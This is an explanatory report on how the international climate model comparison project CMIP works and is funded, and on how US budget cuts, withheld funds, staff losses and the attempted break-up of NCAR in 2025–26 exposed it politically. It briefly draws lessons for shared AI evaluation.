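# Political exposure of publicly funded climate model comparison, and what it implies for shared AI evaluation

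## How climate model comparison works and who pays for it

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) is an international project in which institutions that build climate models run the same experiments and publish the results for anyone to compare. It began in 1995 and works in phases of several years each. The seventh phase, CMIP7, is under way. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), an international body that coordinates climate research, oversees CMIP. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate science for governments, relies heavily on CMIP results.

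CMIP has little money of its own. National governments pay for the models, the supercomputers and most of the people. Since 2025 the United States, long a leader of the project, has cut, reorganised or left several of the institutions involved. How the project copes also matters for AI evaluation, a younger field concerned with the structured testing of AI models' abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Governments that want to test competing models by common methods will have to decide what happens if a government withdraws.

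### What a climate model is and why scientists compare several

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land surface, ice and living things, and the exchanges between them. It divides the globe into cells and calculates, in short time steps, how air, water and heat pass from one cell to the next. Early models used cells tens of degrees across. The most detailed now use cells of about a quarter of a degree, according to *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the design of the project's current phase. Many models, called Earth system models, also simulate the carbon cycle and atmospheric chemistry.

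A cloud is much smaller than a model's grid cell, so modellers have to represent clouds and many other small processes with simplified formulas, which differ from centre to centre. CMIP's stated reason for comparing models is to show which results hold across many of them and which depend on one centre's choices.

Comparison can also show why models disagree. In the late 1980s, a project called FANGIO imposed the same change in sea surface temperature on 19 versions of atmospheric models. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, a history of CMIP by Durack, Taylor and colleagues (2025), recounts that the models differed widely in how strongly they responded, mainly because of clouds.

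Comparison projects also open models to outside scrutiny. Before these projects, modelling groups mostly analysed their own output or let close collaborators do it. In CMIP's third phase, error reports from outside users led to the withdrawal of every simulation from one centre, whose model had a serious bug. Comparison can still miss faults that models share. Dunne and colleagues point out that observed sea surface temperature trends in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of or outside the range that the previous phase's models simulated.

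### One round, from design to data

A round of CMIP starts when the modelling centres, the institutions that build and run global climate models, are asked whether they want another one. Durack and colleagues say CMIP would end if the centres decided the science was not worth the effort. If the centres agree to a new round, a group of scientists called the CMIP Panel consults the field and publishes a list of experiments.

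Every centre must run a set of experiments called the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate). The control experiment simulates 400 years or more under the conditions of 1850, which shows how much the model's climate drifts when outside conditions stay constant. Other experiments quadruple carbon dioxide all at once or raise it by 1% a year. The historical experiment simulates 1850 to 2021, so that scientists can check the model against observations. The basic set totals roughly 1,150 simulated years at the lengths that Dunne and colleagues recommend.

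Everything beyond the DECK is optional. The Assessment Fast Track, new in this phase, is a short list of experiments that the next IPCC reports need most, including projections of future climate under different emissions paths. *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes seven such paths. CMIP has encouraged centres to run the "high" and "very low" paths first, so that researchers studying regional climate and its impacts can start work. CMIP also lists 42 community projects that pursue narrower questions on their own timetables.

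The centres also need common inputs, which modellers call forcings, such as records of greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions, sunlight and land use. In the fifth phase there was little standardisation, and even two American models used different volcanic and land-use records. Since the sixth phase, specialist teams have prepared one collection for all centres. This makes results much easier to compare, but one team's mistake can now affect many centres. In February 2026 a community member spotted a discontinuity in the ozone data, and CMIP (2026) advised centres that depend on those data to rerun their historical simulations if they could.

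Modelling centres then format their finished simulations, which is tedious but necessary for the data to be useful. Each file holds one variable under a fixed name ("pr" is precipitation), in a standard file type with standard labels, so that one analysis script can read every model's output. Before publishing, a centre must also register its model and grid, fill in a common description of the model, and get its files through automatic checks. It then publishes the files on the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF), the linked national data centres that store and distribute CMIP results. ESGF's new software was ready for CMIP7 data by 4 June 2026, about three weeks later than planned.

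Anyone may download the data after publication. Researchers outside the centres that produced the simulations do most of the analysis, and IPCC authors assess the resulting papers.

Dingley and colleagues expected more than 30 centres to take part in CMIP7 and to contribute over five million gigabytes of data. CMIP says that more than 50 centres took part in the previous phase and are now preparing for this one. The lower figure is safer because it comes from the people running the round, writing in May 2026. The best guide to the number of countries is still the sixth phase, for which CMIP counts 48 institutions from 26 countries.

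### Who pays for each layer

The system has four layers: the national modelling centres, the data archive, the coordinating bodies and the IPCC assessment. Each has a different payer.

The modelling centres do the expensive part, and their own governments, rather than CMIP, pay for it through weather services, space agencies, research councils and energy ministries. Dunne and colleagues write that centres, forcing-data teams and archives lack "structural funding", so they participate ad hoc, on national money given for differing national reasons. They say this arrangement keeps the quality of research high, but its stop-start rhythm makes a steady supply of climate information hard to achieve. John Dunne, who co-chairs the CMIP Panel and works at a US government laboratory, listed the "huge in kind contribution from national funders" among the year's successes in his April report to WCRP's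 scientific committee, *Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) and WCRP-ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)* (Dunne, 2026). In-kind contributions are staff time and computing that a funder gives in place of cash, and a funder can withdraw them. O'Rourke, the director of CMIP's office, says in *CMIP* that a more regular service would need dedicated staff and resources, "not in kind".

When a centre decides whether to take part, it is therefore deciding how to spend national money. CMIP cannot order a centre to run an experiment, and it has no funds to replace a lost grant or rehire a dismissed modeller, so it is exposed to the politics of every government that funds a centre.

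Those politics are awkward even in quiet years, because the centres carry most of the cost while much of the scientific credit goes to whoever analyses the data, often in another country. A finance ministry looking for savings could reasonably ask what it gets in return. The best answer is access to the pooled data. According to *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling* (Harvey, 2026), American groups put about 1 petabyte (a million gigabytes) into the previous phase and gained the use of about 15. Scattered funding also has an advantage, since cutting any single budget line would not end the project. Harvey judges that CMIP will carry on with or without the United States.

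The archive has less formal backing. In the early 1990s the US Department of Energy hosted the data of CMIP's forerunner and gave computer time to 12 modelling groups from around the world. The data later outgrew any one host, and data centres in several countries took over parts of the job. Durack and colleagues report that ESGF's developers did not expect money to run it as an operating service; several groups with separate funding now support it. No formal agreement ties ESGF to WCRP or CMIP, so the arrangement depends heavily on goodwill and habit. Dunne listed the lack of an agreement among the project's "ongoing concerns".

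Coordination costs little by comparison. WCRP's co-sponsors fund it, and it also acknowledges voluntary contributions from certain countries. The World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency, hosts its secretariat in Geneva. The European Space Agency (ESA), which European governments fund jointly, pays for CMIP's own office in Harwell, England. When ESA announced the plan, it committed to at least five years from March 2022, and SpaceNews reported that a contractor had won a five-year, €4 million deal to staff the office. That is around €800,000 a year to coordinate dozens of centres. ESA's initial commitment ends in early 2027.

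The IPCC is a separate organisation from CMIP, though people often confuse the two. It runs no models and pays for no simulations. Governments support it mainly through voluntary contributions, and its authors work unpaid, on time their employers give them. It influences CMIP through its schedule, because centres want their results out early enough for IPCC authors to assess. In May 2026 governments had still not agreed when the next reports would appear, so the centres were working with what Dingley and colleagues called "a moving deadline".

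### How American money reaches the modelling groups

Four American groups usually take part in CMIP, and each answers to a different agency:

- the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), under the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA);
- the Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS), under the space agency NASA;
- the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), which the National Science Foundation funds;
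- the Department of Energy's group, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California houses.

Money for all of them starts as a budget request, the president's proposal for spending in the coming fiscal year. The request has no legal force. Congress sets the funding through appropriations, money it votes for a stated purpose, and often departs from the request. A request to close a laboratory shows what the White House wants and may frighten people into leaving, but it takes no money away. Dunne, speaking as a GFDL scientist, told Harvey that the laboratory would keep to what Congress had funded "until we are told otherwise".

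After Congress appropriates money for a laboratory, the executive may still withhold it, meaning delay or refuse to spend it. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts withholding and requires the president to notify Congress, but even if the withholding is illegal, the laboratory can't pay salaries with money it hasn't received. In February 2026 the White House held back money for NASA science missions, a month after Congress passed the spending bill that provided it.

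The last step depends on who runs the laboratory. GFDL and GISS are parts of their agencies, so an order about federal staff or buildings applies to them directly. NCAR and Lawrence Livermore are "federally funded research and development centers", which agencies sponsor to meet long-term needs and outside organisations operate. A consortium of universities manages NCAR under a cooperative agreement, a federal award that funds public work and keeps the agency involved. The agency has more say than it would under an ordinary grant, but it is not buying a service for its own use, as it would under a contract. NCAR's staff work for the consortium, so the government cannot dismiss them individually, but it can change the award, decline to renew it, or hand a facility to another operator.

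### Political exposure

Political exposure is the degree to which one government can stop, shrink or redirect a function that others share. In climate modelling it takes three forms.

The most visible way a modelling centre can be harmed is by losing money, whether Congress cuts an appropriation or the executive withholds one. A centre can also lose people or facilities while its budget looks healthy on paper. NOAA lost more than 2,000 employees in 2025, some of them modellers who would have worked on CMIP7, and a later appropriation does not restore their knowledge of the model. Finally, the government can change a centre's remit (what it may study) without closing it. This is the hardest to see from abroad, since the centre keeps its name, its staff and quite possibly its budget, and still appears on every list of participants.

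Funder share, the fraction of a body's yearly income that comes from one source, is a workable measure of exposure for an office with a single payer. It works badly for a network, where exposure depends on whether anyone else can take over the work. The Department of Energy has historically contributed fewer simulations to CMIP than the other three American groups, so judged by model output alone, its departure would be the easiest of the four to absorb. But it has also helped set the quality standards for everyone's data and run one of the few hubs in the world that hold a global collection of the results. Harvey reported that, as of March 2026, it was unclear whether the department would do either for CMIP7.

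## Budget cuts, withheld money and lost staff at US government centres

GFDL and GISS are parts of federal agencies, so their annual funding depends on the White House and Congress. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the White House asked Congress to close GFDL and to cut NASA's science budget, which supports GISS, by nearly half. Congress refused both requests. Both laboratories still lost staff, and GISS lost its building, through decisions that Congress never voted on.

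### What the White House proposed and what Congress enacted

The plan for GFDL became public in April 2025 through a leaked memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that drafts the president's budget request and later controls the release of appropriated money. ProPublica, which saw the memo, reported that the budget office wanted to cut NOAA's funding by 27% and funding for NOAA's research office, which runs GFDL and nine other laboratories, by 74%. The 74% cut would have ended the research office as a separate division.

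The formal request went further and gave the research office no funding. NOAA wrote that it "eliminates all funding for climate, weather, and ocean Laboratories and Cooperative Institutes", according to Axios' *New NOAA document spells out further deep Trump cuts*. Cooperative institutes are university centres that do research jointly with NOAA staff. In *NOAA Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research FY 2026 Presidential Budget*, Sen. Cantwell's office counted only eight programmes that would survive by moving elsewhere in NOAA. Research supercomputing was one of them, so NOAA would have kept its research computers but closed the laboratory that builds climate models to run on them. NOAA's communications director, Kim Doster, told Axios that the request gave the agency ample resources while cutting "politically driven programs".

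The House and Senate drafts both kept the research office, as did the law Congress passed in January 2026. The Congressional Research Service, in *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2025, updated in March 2026), puts the office's funding at about $0.70 billion in fiscal 2025 and $0.63 billion in fiscal 2026. The drop of nearly 10% probably overstates the loss, because Congress also moved some of the office's programmes to the National Weather Service, whose budget rose by 8%. These totals do not show how much GFDL received.

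Congress also rejected most of the proposed cuts to NASA science. According to a staff report by House Science Committee Democrats on the agency's conduct in 2025, the White House proposed a cut of 47% and Congress enacted one of 1.1%. For Earth science, GISS's field, the White House proposed 53% and Congress enacted 1.9%.

### Money that Congress voted and the White House held back

After the president signs an appropriation into law, the budget office must release the money, by period or by project, before an agency can spend it. This step, called apportionment, is ordinarily meant to stop agencies from running out of money before the year ends. In February 2026 the budget office used it to hold back money for science projects that Congress had just funded, as Decker (2026) reported in *White House withholds NASA science funds*.

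In its publicly available *Guidance to Limit Commitments in Advance of SMD Apportionment* (2026), NASA headquarters told the finance chiefs of its centres to stop making new commitments, including contracts, card purchases and travel, on 17 named projects. Once the signed apportionment arrived, the centres were to cancel any commitments that were not yet binding, and headquarters would lock the budgets. NASA expected the hold to last ten business days, with a possible extension. The hold exempted salaries and money left over from the previous year.

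Eight of the 17 projects involve observing the Earth, including satellites that measure rainfall and others that track water and ice through changes in gravity. None is a climate modelling project, so the pause did not directly stop work on GISS's model, although Harvey, reporting in March, treated it as casting doubt on NASA's part in CMIP7. The pause is more likely to affect modellers gradually, because they check their models against satellite records.

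The White House had tried to cut deeply or cancel almost all of the paused projects in its 2026 request, which suggests that the pause was meant to impose those cuts anyway. Jack Kiraly of the Planetary Society, which lobbies for space science, called it "a new attempt" to carry out the rejected request, according to AIP's *The Week of Feb 16, 2026* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds NASA, said the budget director was breaking the law. Later that month, the budget office authorised the release of NASA's full funding with an unusual restriction, according to a *Nature* report relayed in Slashdot's *White House Stalls Release of Approved US Science Budgets*. The restriction narrowed the hold to ten programmes, so most of NASA's science money could be released.

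Even released money may go unspent or be spent on something else. For example, in fiscal 2025 Congress passed a single law to cover the remaining months of the year, which gave NOAA $6.1 billion without dividing it among the agency's offices. Under the leaked April memo, the Commerce Department, NOAA's parent, was to use "all allowable authorities and flexibilities" to bring 2025 spending into line with the plan for 2026, which Congress had not yet considered. Scientific American's *Proposed Trump Cuts to NOAA Threaten Hurricane Hunters and Toxic Algal Bloom Monitoring* found no sign at the time that NOAA had complied. But by September, the Congressional Research Service had noted reports that the research office and three others would spend less than Congress had approved. NOAA's spending plan was not public, so outsiders could not tell how much less.

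### Carrying out a request before Congress decides

If the House Democrats' account is right, NASA went further than NOAA. They allege that the agency's political appointees began carrying out the 2026 budget request soon after its release in May 2025, eight months before Congress rejected most of it. When a senior official asked at a June meeting whether this was the plan, NASA's chief of staff answered, "Yes, you should assume that is what you will be doing."

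In one of their cases, NASA cancelled a project to fly aircraft with partly electric engines on the day the full budget request came out, ended the contracts and reassigned the staff. Congress then funded the project, and NASA had to revive it in 2026. By then one of the two aircraft could no longer fly within the project, and NASA will get much less data from the other than planned. At Goddard Space Flight Center, which includes GISS, managers took most of the engineers off a proposed X-ray telescope because the budget request had no money for that class of mission. The team's proposal then failed NASA's cost and schedule rules, and headquarters rejected it.

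The report comes from one party, and NASA's leaders repeatedly denied the charge in 2025, but it is based on internal emails, a memo and a recording, which make a flat denial hard to believe. None of its three case studies concerns climate modelling, so they cannot show that GISS's model suffered in the same way. They are still evidence that a budget request alone can cause lasting damage. Managers stop assigning people to a programme they expect to lose its funding, and restoring the money a year later does not recover the work missed in the meantime.

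### How GISS lost its building

On 24 April 2025 NASA officials told the staff of GISS to leave their offices in upper Manhattan by the end of May. The order affected about 130 scientists. According to unnamed sources in Scientific American's *Why Is NASA Shuttering This Iconic Institute in New York City?*, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk then led, had proposed the move to NASA administrators, who agreed because they feared for their own jobs. NASA described the move as part of a government-wide review of leases.

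The move does not appear to have saved money. Columbia University leases the building to another federal agency for $3.03 million a year until August 2031, according to *Trump administration cancels lease for NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies*, from Space.com, and GISS staff said the lease would stay in force until 2031. The remaining rent would come to about $19 million. GISS's director, Gavin Schmidt, told Scientific American that an outside panel had examined the lease for NASA a year earlier and found that staying was the most efficient choice. Later in 2025, a union at Goddard pointed out that NASA was still paying rent on the offices, according to AIP.

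NASA kept the institute itself and told its scientists to work remotely while it looked for other space. Schmidt said the science would continue because "people, not … buildings" do it, and he was at least partly right. NASA GISS's *About GISS* lists papers from 2026 and still describes a laboratory in New York City. But Schmidt also called his staff "shell-shocked and anxious", and in March 2026 Kate Marvel, one of the institute's best-known climate scientists, resigned. *NASA Is Losing Its Climate Expertise* (Cowing, 2026) quotes her explanation that doing the best science "can't be here anymore". One resignation is little evidence of how many staff are leaving, but it suggests that a scientist may leave over the outlook for the work even when Congress has protected the budget.

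GFDL has a newer lease, which runs through 2044, on a building owned by Princeton University. That offers little reassurance, because GISS still had six years left on its own lease.

### Staff whom the government does not employ

GFDL's dependence on Princeton goes well beyond the building. Ramaswamy (2025), in *GFDL Review 2025*, a presentation by the laboratory's director to outside reviewers, divides its people into three groups:

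| Employer | People | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 108 | 38% |
| Contractors | 45 | 16% |
| University partners | 128 | 46% |
| Total | 281 | 100% |

The university partners are Princeton's cooperative institute for modelling the Earth system and the consortium that manages NCAR. Their share has grown since fiscal 2022, when they employed 90 people at the laboratory. Some of the 128 are students, interns or visitors who would have left soon anyway, but others hold long-term posts in central parts of GFDL's work.

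NOAA funds cooperative institutes through five-year cooperative agreements. It may renew an agreement for five more years, after which universities must compete for a new one. If the Commerce Department ended Princeton's award early, the university would have to pay the scientists from its own funds or let them go. If it let them go, GFDL would lose the people who maintain part of its model. This could happen without a vote in Congress, and the loss would not show up in the number of federal employees or in GFDL's appropriation.

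The department took such a step on 8 April 2025, when it announced action against about $4 million in awards to a Princeton programme that includes the cooperative institute. ProPublica describes the action as a suspension. That sum equals about 8% of the $49 million that GFDL had from all sources in fiscal 2024. The department objected to the content of the research, which it said promoted "exaggerated and implausible climate threats". Not all of the 128 people depended on these awards, so this decision affected fewer than the 46% that such decisions could affect.

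An agency can do similar harm by paying late. In April 2025 the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was personally reviewing every funding commitment above $100,000, and some cooperative institutes had not yet received any of their 2025 money. Waleed Abdalati, who directs the largest one, told Scientific American that his institute would have to lay off or furlough people if the delay continued. Universities can cover a gap of a few weeks, but few could pay dozens of salaries for a year without knowing whether the government would reimburse them.

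### Lost employees

The largest staff losses came from layoffs, early retirement and offers of several months' pay to those who resigned. More than 2,000 people left NOAA in 2025. Its workforce, measured in full-time posts, fell by roughly a tenth, from over 12,200 in fiscal 2024 to just over 11,000 in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). The two figures do not conflict, because they cover different periods and the first counts departures rather than posts. NASA lost nearly 4,000 employees, about a fifth of its civil servants.

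Neither total shows how many climate modellers left, and for CMIP it matters more which ones left than how many. Under a voluntary scheme, employees choose whether to leave, so the agency cannot easily protect a small team in which perhaps two people understand the ocean code. Dunne expected "a scramble" at GFDL to make sure that no essential skill was missing. He spoke of the laboratory's reliance on institutional memory, much of which is unwritten.

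In the January 2026 law, Congress encouraged NOAA to fill critical vacancies. But the White House had asked to cut 2,456 more NOAA posts that year, and it asked to cut about 1,500 for fiscal 2027. These repeated proposals give modellers with other offers good reason to be wary of taking a job at NOAA.

### The fiscal 2027 round

In April 2026 the White House again asked to abolish NOAA's research office, along with its laboratories and cooperative institutes. Saving Seafood (2026) reported that NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, told the House Science Committee that the cuts would not curtail the agency's research projects. His statement is hard to reconcile with the request, which would end climate research at the agency. Members of both parties raised concerns.

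The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) puts the cut to NOAA at $1.1 billion, while press accounts put it at $1.6 billion. The difference is probably the $507 million from an earlier infrastructure law that Congress counted towards NOAA's 2026 total.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill in May by 32 votes to 28, on party lines (E&E News, *House panel OKs funding bill with NOAA, science cuts*). The Republican majority set the research office's funding 2% below its 2026 level and told NOAA not to close or merge its laboratories, but it cut NASA science by 17% (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Senate appropriators, also under Republican control, published a draft on 12 November that raises NASA science funding slightly. The draft again rejects abolishing the research office and keeps funding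 for most of its programmes level or slightly higher (Gerard, 2026, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents to fund federal weather*).

The NASA amounts below come from *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026), and the Senate's NOAA total comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

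| | 2026 request | 2026 law | 2027 request | 2027 House committee bill | 2027 Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA, total appropriations | $4.5bn | $6.1bn | $4.5bn | $5.8bn | $6.2bn |
| NOAA research office | nothing | $0.63bn | nothing | 2% less than 2026 | level or slightly up |
| NASA science | 47% cut | about $7.3bn | $3.9bn | $6bn | $7.43bn |

None of the 2027 figures is law. By mid-November the full House had not voted on its bill, and the Senate committee had not scheduled a meeting on its draft. A stopgap law funds the agencies until 11 December 2026. Congress must pass full-year bills or another stopgap by then.

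### Where the four American groups stand on CMIP7

The clearest public statements on participation come from Harvey's reporting in March 2026. GFDL planned to take part in the round. Dunne, a co-chair of the CMIP Panel, needs his government's permission to travel to its meetings, and he had the administration's approval to attend a CMIP workshop in Kyoto that month. A NASA communications officer confirmed that the agency's scientists would be represented in the round, but did not commit GISS to any particular set of experiments. NCAR, which the White House wants to break up, was "operating as normal" while it waited for guidance from the National Science Foundation. A spokesperson at Lawrence Livermore could not say before publication whether the Energy Department's group would take part, and the department has since moved to redirect that group's model.

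The groups made these statements about three months before ESGF's software was ready for CMIP7 data, so the statements are evidence of what the groups intended but not of what they have submitted since. Readers can check the archive to see which of the required and Fast Track experiments appear under each American model's name and how complete they are. This detail matters because a group could honestly call itself a participant after running only the basic set.

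Dunne's worst case was that CMIP7 would fail to improve on the previous phase. That seems unlikely for the project as a whole, with more than 30 centres expected to take part, but it is more likely for an American model whose developers have left. Paul Durack, a CMIP Panel member who used to work at Lawrence Livermore, judged that American leadership had already become "quite diminished" within a year. CMIP7 still has several years to run, so a group that starts late can contribute, though perhaps not in time for the next IPCC reports.

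### What a new Congress can and cannot change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. If the outgoing Congress passes another stopgap spending bill in December, the new majority will help settle the fiscal 2027 budget. Otherwise its first full budget will be for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

The change matters less for GFDL's survival than for funding amounts, because Republican appropriators in both chambers have already refused twice to abolish its parent office. House Democrats opposed the $6 billion for NASA science, and a Democratic majority is unlikely to propose it again. The new majority can also write sums for individual offices and laboratories into law, which the 2025 appropriation did not do. Committee chairs can subpoena documents, whereas the Democratic staff who investigated NASA had to rely largely on leaks.

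Any such law still needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. The same budget office will also control the release of the money. Its director, Russell Vought, told House appropriators in May 2026 that he would not rule out using apportionment to divert appropriated funds, according to Education Week (2026). Vought says the administration has "not impounded a single thing", but he also believes the legal ban on impoundment is unconstitutional. The Senate's drafts respond with new reporting and notification duties, which Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* considers too weak. The foundation campaigns for research funding, so its view is predictable, but it seems right here, because telling Congress that money is late does not force its release.

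Even if Congress funds the vacant posts, former staff may not return, and new modellers need time to learn a model that others spent decades writing. Anyone GFDL hires with fiscal 2028 money would start in October 2027 at the earliest, and by then other centres may have finished their Fast Track runs.

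## The attempt to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research

The university consortium that runs NCAR can sue the government, unlike GFDL and GISS, which belong to federal agencies and cannot take their own agencies to court. In June 2026 the consortium won a court order that stops the government, for now, from handing NCAR's supercomputing centre to another operator. By then it had lost specialists whose posts could take up to three years to fill.

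### Who runs NCAR and who owns its supercomputer

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that pays for research at universities and other outside organizations, set up NCAR in 1960 to do work too large and long-running for any one university. More than 700 people work there, most of them in Boulder, Colorado. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a non-profit consortium of 129 universities and colleges, has run NCAR from the start. UCAR's current cooperative agreement with NSF ends on 30 September 2028.

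NCAR runs its climate simulations at a supercomputing centre in Cheyenne, Wyoming, which opened in 2012. UCAR spends nearly $30 million a year on the facility and employs 60 people there full-time, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*. In one year, 3,752 researchers from more than 400 institutions used it. NOAA, the Air Force and the Navy also rely on its weather modelling.

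NSF paid for the facility's building under a 2010 agreement, and UCAR holds the title. But NSF can direct UCAR to transfer that title, and a memorandum with UCAR's partners in Wyoming names the University of Wyoming as a possible recipient. The same memorandum gives UCAR "sole responsibility and authority" for operating the centre. UCAR also owns any improvement worth $25,000 or more, according to *Plaintiff University Corporation for Atmospheric Research’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). UCAR reads that as including the main supercomputer, Derecho, and a smaller system for AI and data analysis. So UCAR could perhaps still own the computers even if NSF had the building transferred.

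### From a memo to a decision

The White House budget office began planning the break-up in the autumn of 2025. On 19 November Stuart Levenbach, a political appointee there, asked the office's director, Russell Vought, to approve a faster timetable. Under the plan, NSF would spin off the supercomputing centre and two research aircraft and shift NCAR's modelling from climate to weather. NSF would first ask the public for ideas, but the budget office told it that month to redirect the modelling "regardless of the result". The documents describing these plans came out in court. The Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental non-profit, brought the second lawsuit over NCAR, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes them at length.

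Levenbach later told the court that Vought had approved the restructuring as part of the fiscal 2027 budget. But the executive branch went ahead with it before sending the budget request to Congress.

Vought announced on social media on 16 December that NSF "will be breaking up" NCAR, which he called a leading source of "climate alarmism". He said any vital work, such as weather research, would move to another organisation or place. Nobody had warned NCAR or UCAR. The next day NSF wrote to both, saying it would seek views on whether to transfer parts of NCAR or change their scope.

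NSF published its call for comments on 23 January 2026, with a deadline of 13 March. On 4 February, with more than five weeks left, NSF's acting chief of staff, Brian Stone, told a senior official to pursue the transfer of the supercomputing centre to the University of Wyoming. On 12 February an NSF grants officer told NCAR's director that the agency "has decided to transfer stewardship" of the centre, and NSF posted the news on its website the same day.

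NSF counted about 2,500 responses. UCAR's lawyers put the number closer to 3,100 and told the judge that the responses overwhelmingly opposed breaking up NCAR. NSF has admitted that it had not properly considered them when it went to court in the spring. *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer* (Zhang, 2026) reports that NSF had not published them by June. A group of weather and climate scientists published 56 letters on behalf of hundreds of colleagues. Many of these letters opposed the plan, arguing that NCAR's size and the coordination between its facilities make its research good.

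In its February letter NSF also required NCAR to write a smaller operating plan, revise its budget and work with the new operator. It barred NCAR and UCAR from commenting publicly on the restructuring without approval. On 11 March Steven Ellis, the NSF official in charge of the transfer, told UCAR's leaders that he had needed their paperwork "yesterday". When they asked why NSF had made the decision, he replied, "Because NSF has said so."

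NSF meant to transfer only the operation and maintenance of the centre. NCAR's scientists would have kept their research but become customers of the new operator. NCAR, one of the four American modelling groups, would have had to negotiate for time on a computer that its own staff now run.

### UCAR's lawsuit and the government's reply

On 16 March, UCAR sued NSF, NOAA, the Commerce Department and the budget office under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets federal courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or that the agency has not justified. *University Corporation for Atmospheric Research v. National Science Foundation* (Abufarha, 2026) lists the actions that UCAR challenged in addition to the one on the supercomputer: the dismantling of NCAR as a whole, the end of a multi-million-dollar NOAA award, new reporting demands and the restrictions on speech.

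On 3 April UCAR asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that keeps things as they are until the case is over. The request covered only the supercomputing centre, probably because NSF had put its decision about the centre in writing, while the rest of the break-up was still only in announcements and internal plans.

UCAR's most basic argument was that NSF lacked the power to do this. The clause in the cooperative agreement covers title to the building, but it does not allow NSF to take the management of the supercomputing centre away from UCAR while UCAR still runs the rest of NCAR. UCAR also argued that funding part of a facility does not give an agency control over who manages it. Finally, it pointed to federal rules that require an agency ending part of an award to give its reasons in writing and, if it is acting because the recipient broke the terms, to let the recipient object.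 NSF had neither given reasons nor accused UCAR of breaking any terms.

NSF answered that there was nothing to challenge yet. Courts can review only "final agency action", and NSF described the transfer as a proposal. UCAR was still running the centre under its existing agreement. NSF had not received a usable offer from any new operator, and would have to evaluate one before making an award. According to Eos, Marianne Kies, a lawyer for NSF, told the judge on 7 May, "Plaintiff is in the wrong court at the wrong time." NSF did not deny what its officials had written and said to UCAR, but suggested that UCAR might have misinterpreted it.

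The University of Wyoming filed a brief supporting NSF, arguing that the court should discount UCAR's financial losses because UCAR's contracts could be transferred to the university. UCAR replied that some contracts could be transferred only with the other party's consent and others could not be transferred at all.

### Why the judge blocked the transfer

Judge R. Brooke Jackson granted the injunction on 1 June. He first had to decide whether NSF's action was final, so that the court could hear the case. Under a test that the Supreme Court set in 1997, an agency's action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Jackson found the February letter unambiguous on the first point. The officer who signed it had the authority to terminate UCAR's agreement, her superiors had told her to send it, and NSF had announced the same decision to the public. He also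 found legal consequences, because NSF had given UCAR new duties, such as preparing plans for the handover. Choosing the new operator was a separate decision that could come later.

Jackson, quoting another court, wrote that UCAR was "not required to wait until the guillotine fell". This part of the ruling may matter most to organizations in UCAR's position. If NSF had won on this point, a funder could announce a transfer and make the recipient prepare for it, and staff could leave, all before a judge could review the decision.

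Jackson then found that UCAR was likely to win because NSF's decision was probably "arbitrary and capricious", which in this area of law means that an agency has not reasoned its way to its decision. UCAR needed to succeed on only one of its four grounds. NSF had given no explanation for the transfer beyond a general "restructuring effort", and had never expressed dissatisfaction with how UCAR ran the centre. It had also promised to consider public comments and then decided a month before the deadline, which suggested to Jackson that the outcome was "predetermined".

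Internal messages show that officials wanted the transfer because they objected to UCAR's diversity programmes and to the use of its research to support climate policy. Jackson refused to consider these reasons as a defence, because an agency must rely on the reasons it gave when it acted. He added that they would not have helped much. NSF planned to leave the research with UCAR and transfer only the operation of the machine, so it is hard to see how the transfer would have addressed either objection.

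### A quarrel over a county clerk

UCAR believes the real motive was a dispute between President Trump and Colorado over Tina Peters, a former county clerk who was in state prison for crimes connected with the 2020 presidential election. Trump wanted her freed, but a president cannot pardon state crimes, and Governor Jared Polis had refused to release her. On 15 December Trump called Polis "weak and pathetic". Vought announced the break-up of NCAR the next day. A senior White House official connected the two, telling reporters that Coloradans would be better served by a governor who "actually wanted to work with President Trump".

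That week, the Transportation Department also cancelled $109 million for Colorado, the Energy Department announced plans to end another $615 million, and the federal emergency agency turned down two requests for disaster relief. According to The Colorado Sun, UCAR has since added to its evidence a 15 December email in which Emily Underwood, a White House aide, summoned officials from several agencies, including the budget office, to an urgent call that day. She asked them to bring "immediate actions" they could take "with respect to Colorado".

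Before that email became part of UCAR's case, Jackson wrote only that the evidence supported an inference that retaliation played "at least some role". He has not ruled on UCAR's separate claim that the government violated the Constitution by punishing a state for using its own powers over elections and criminal justice.

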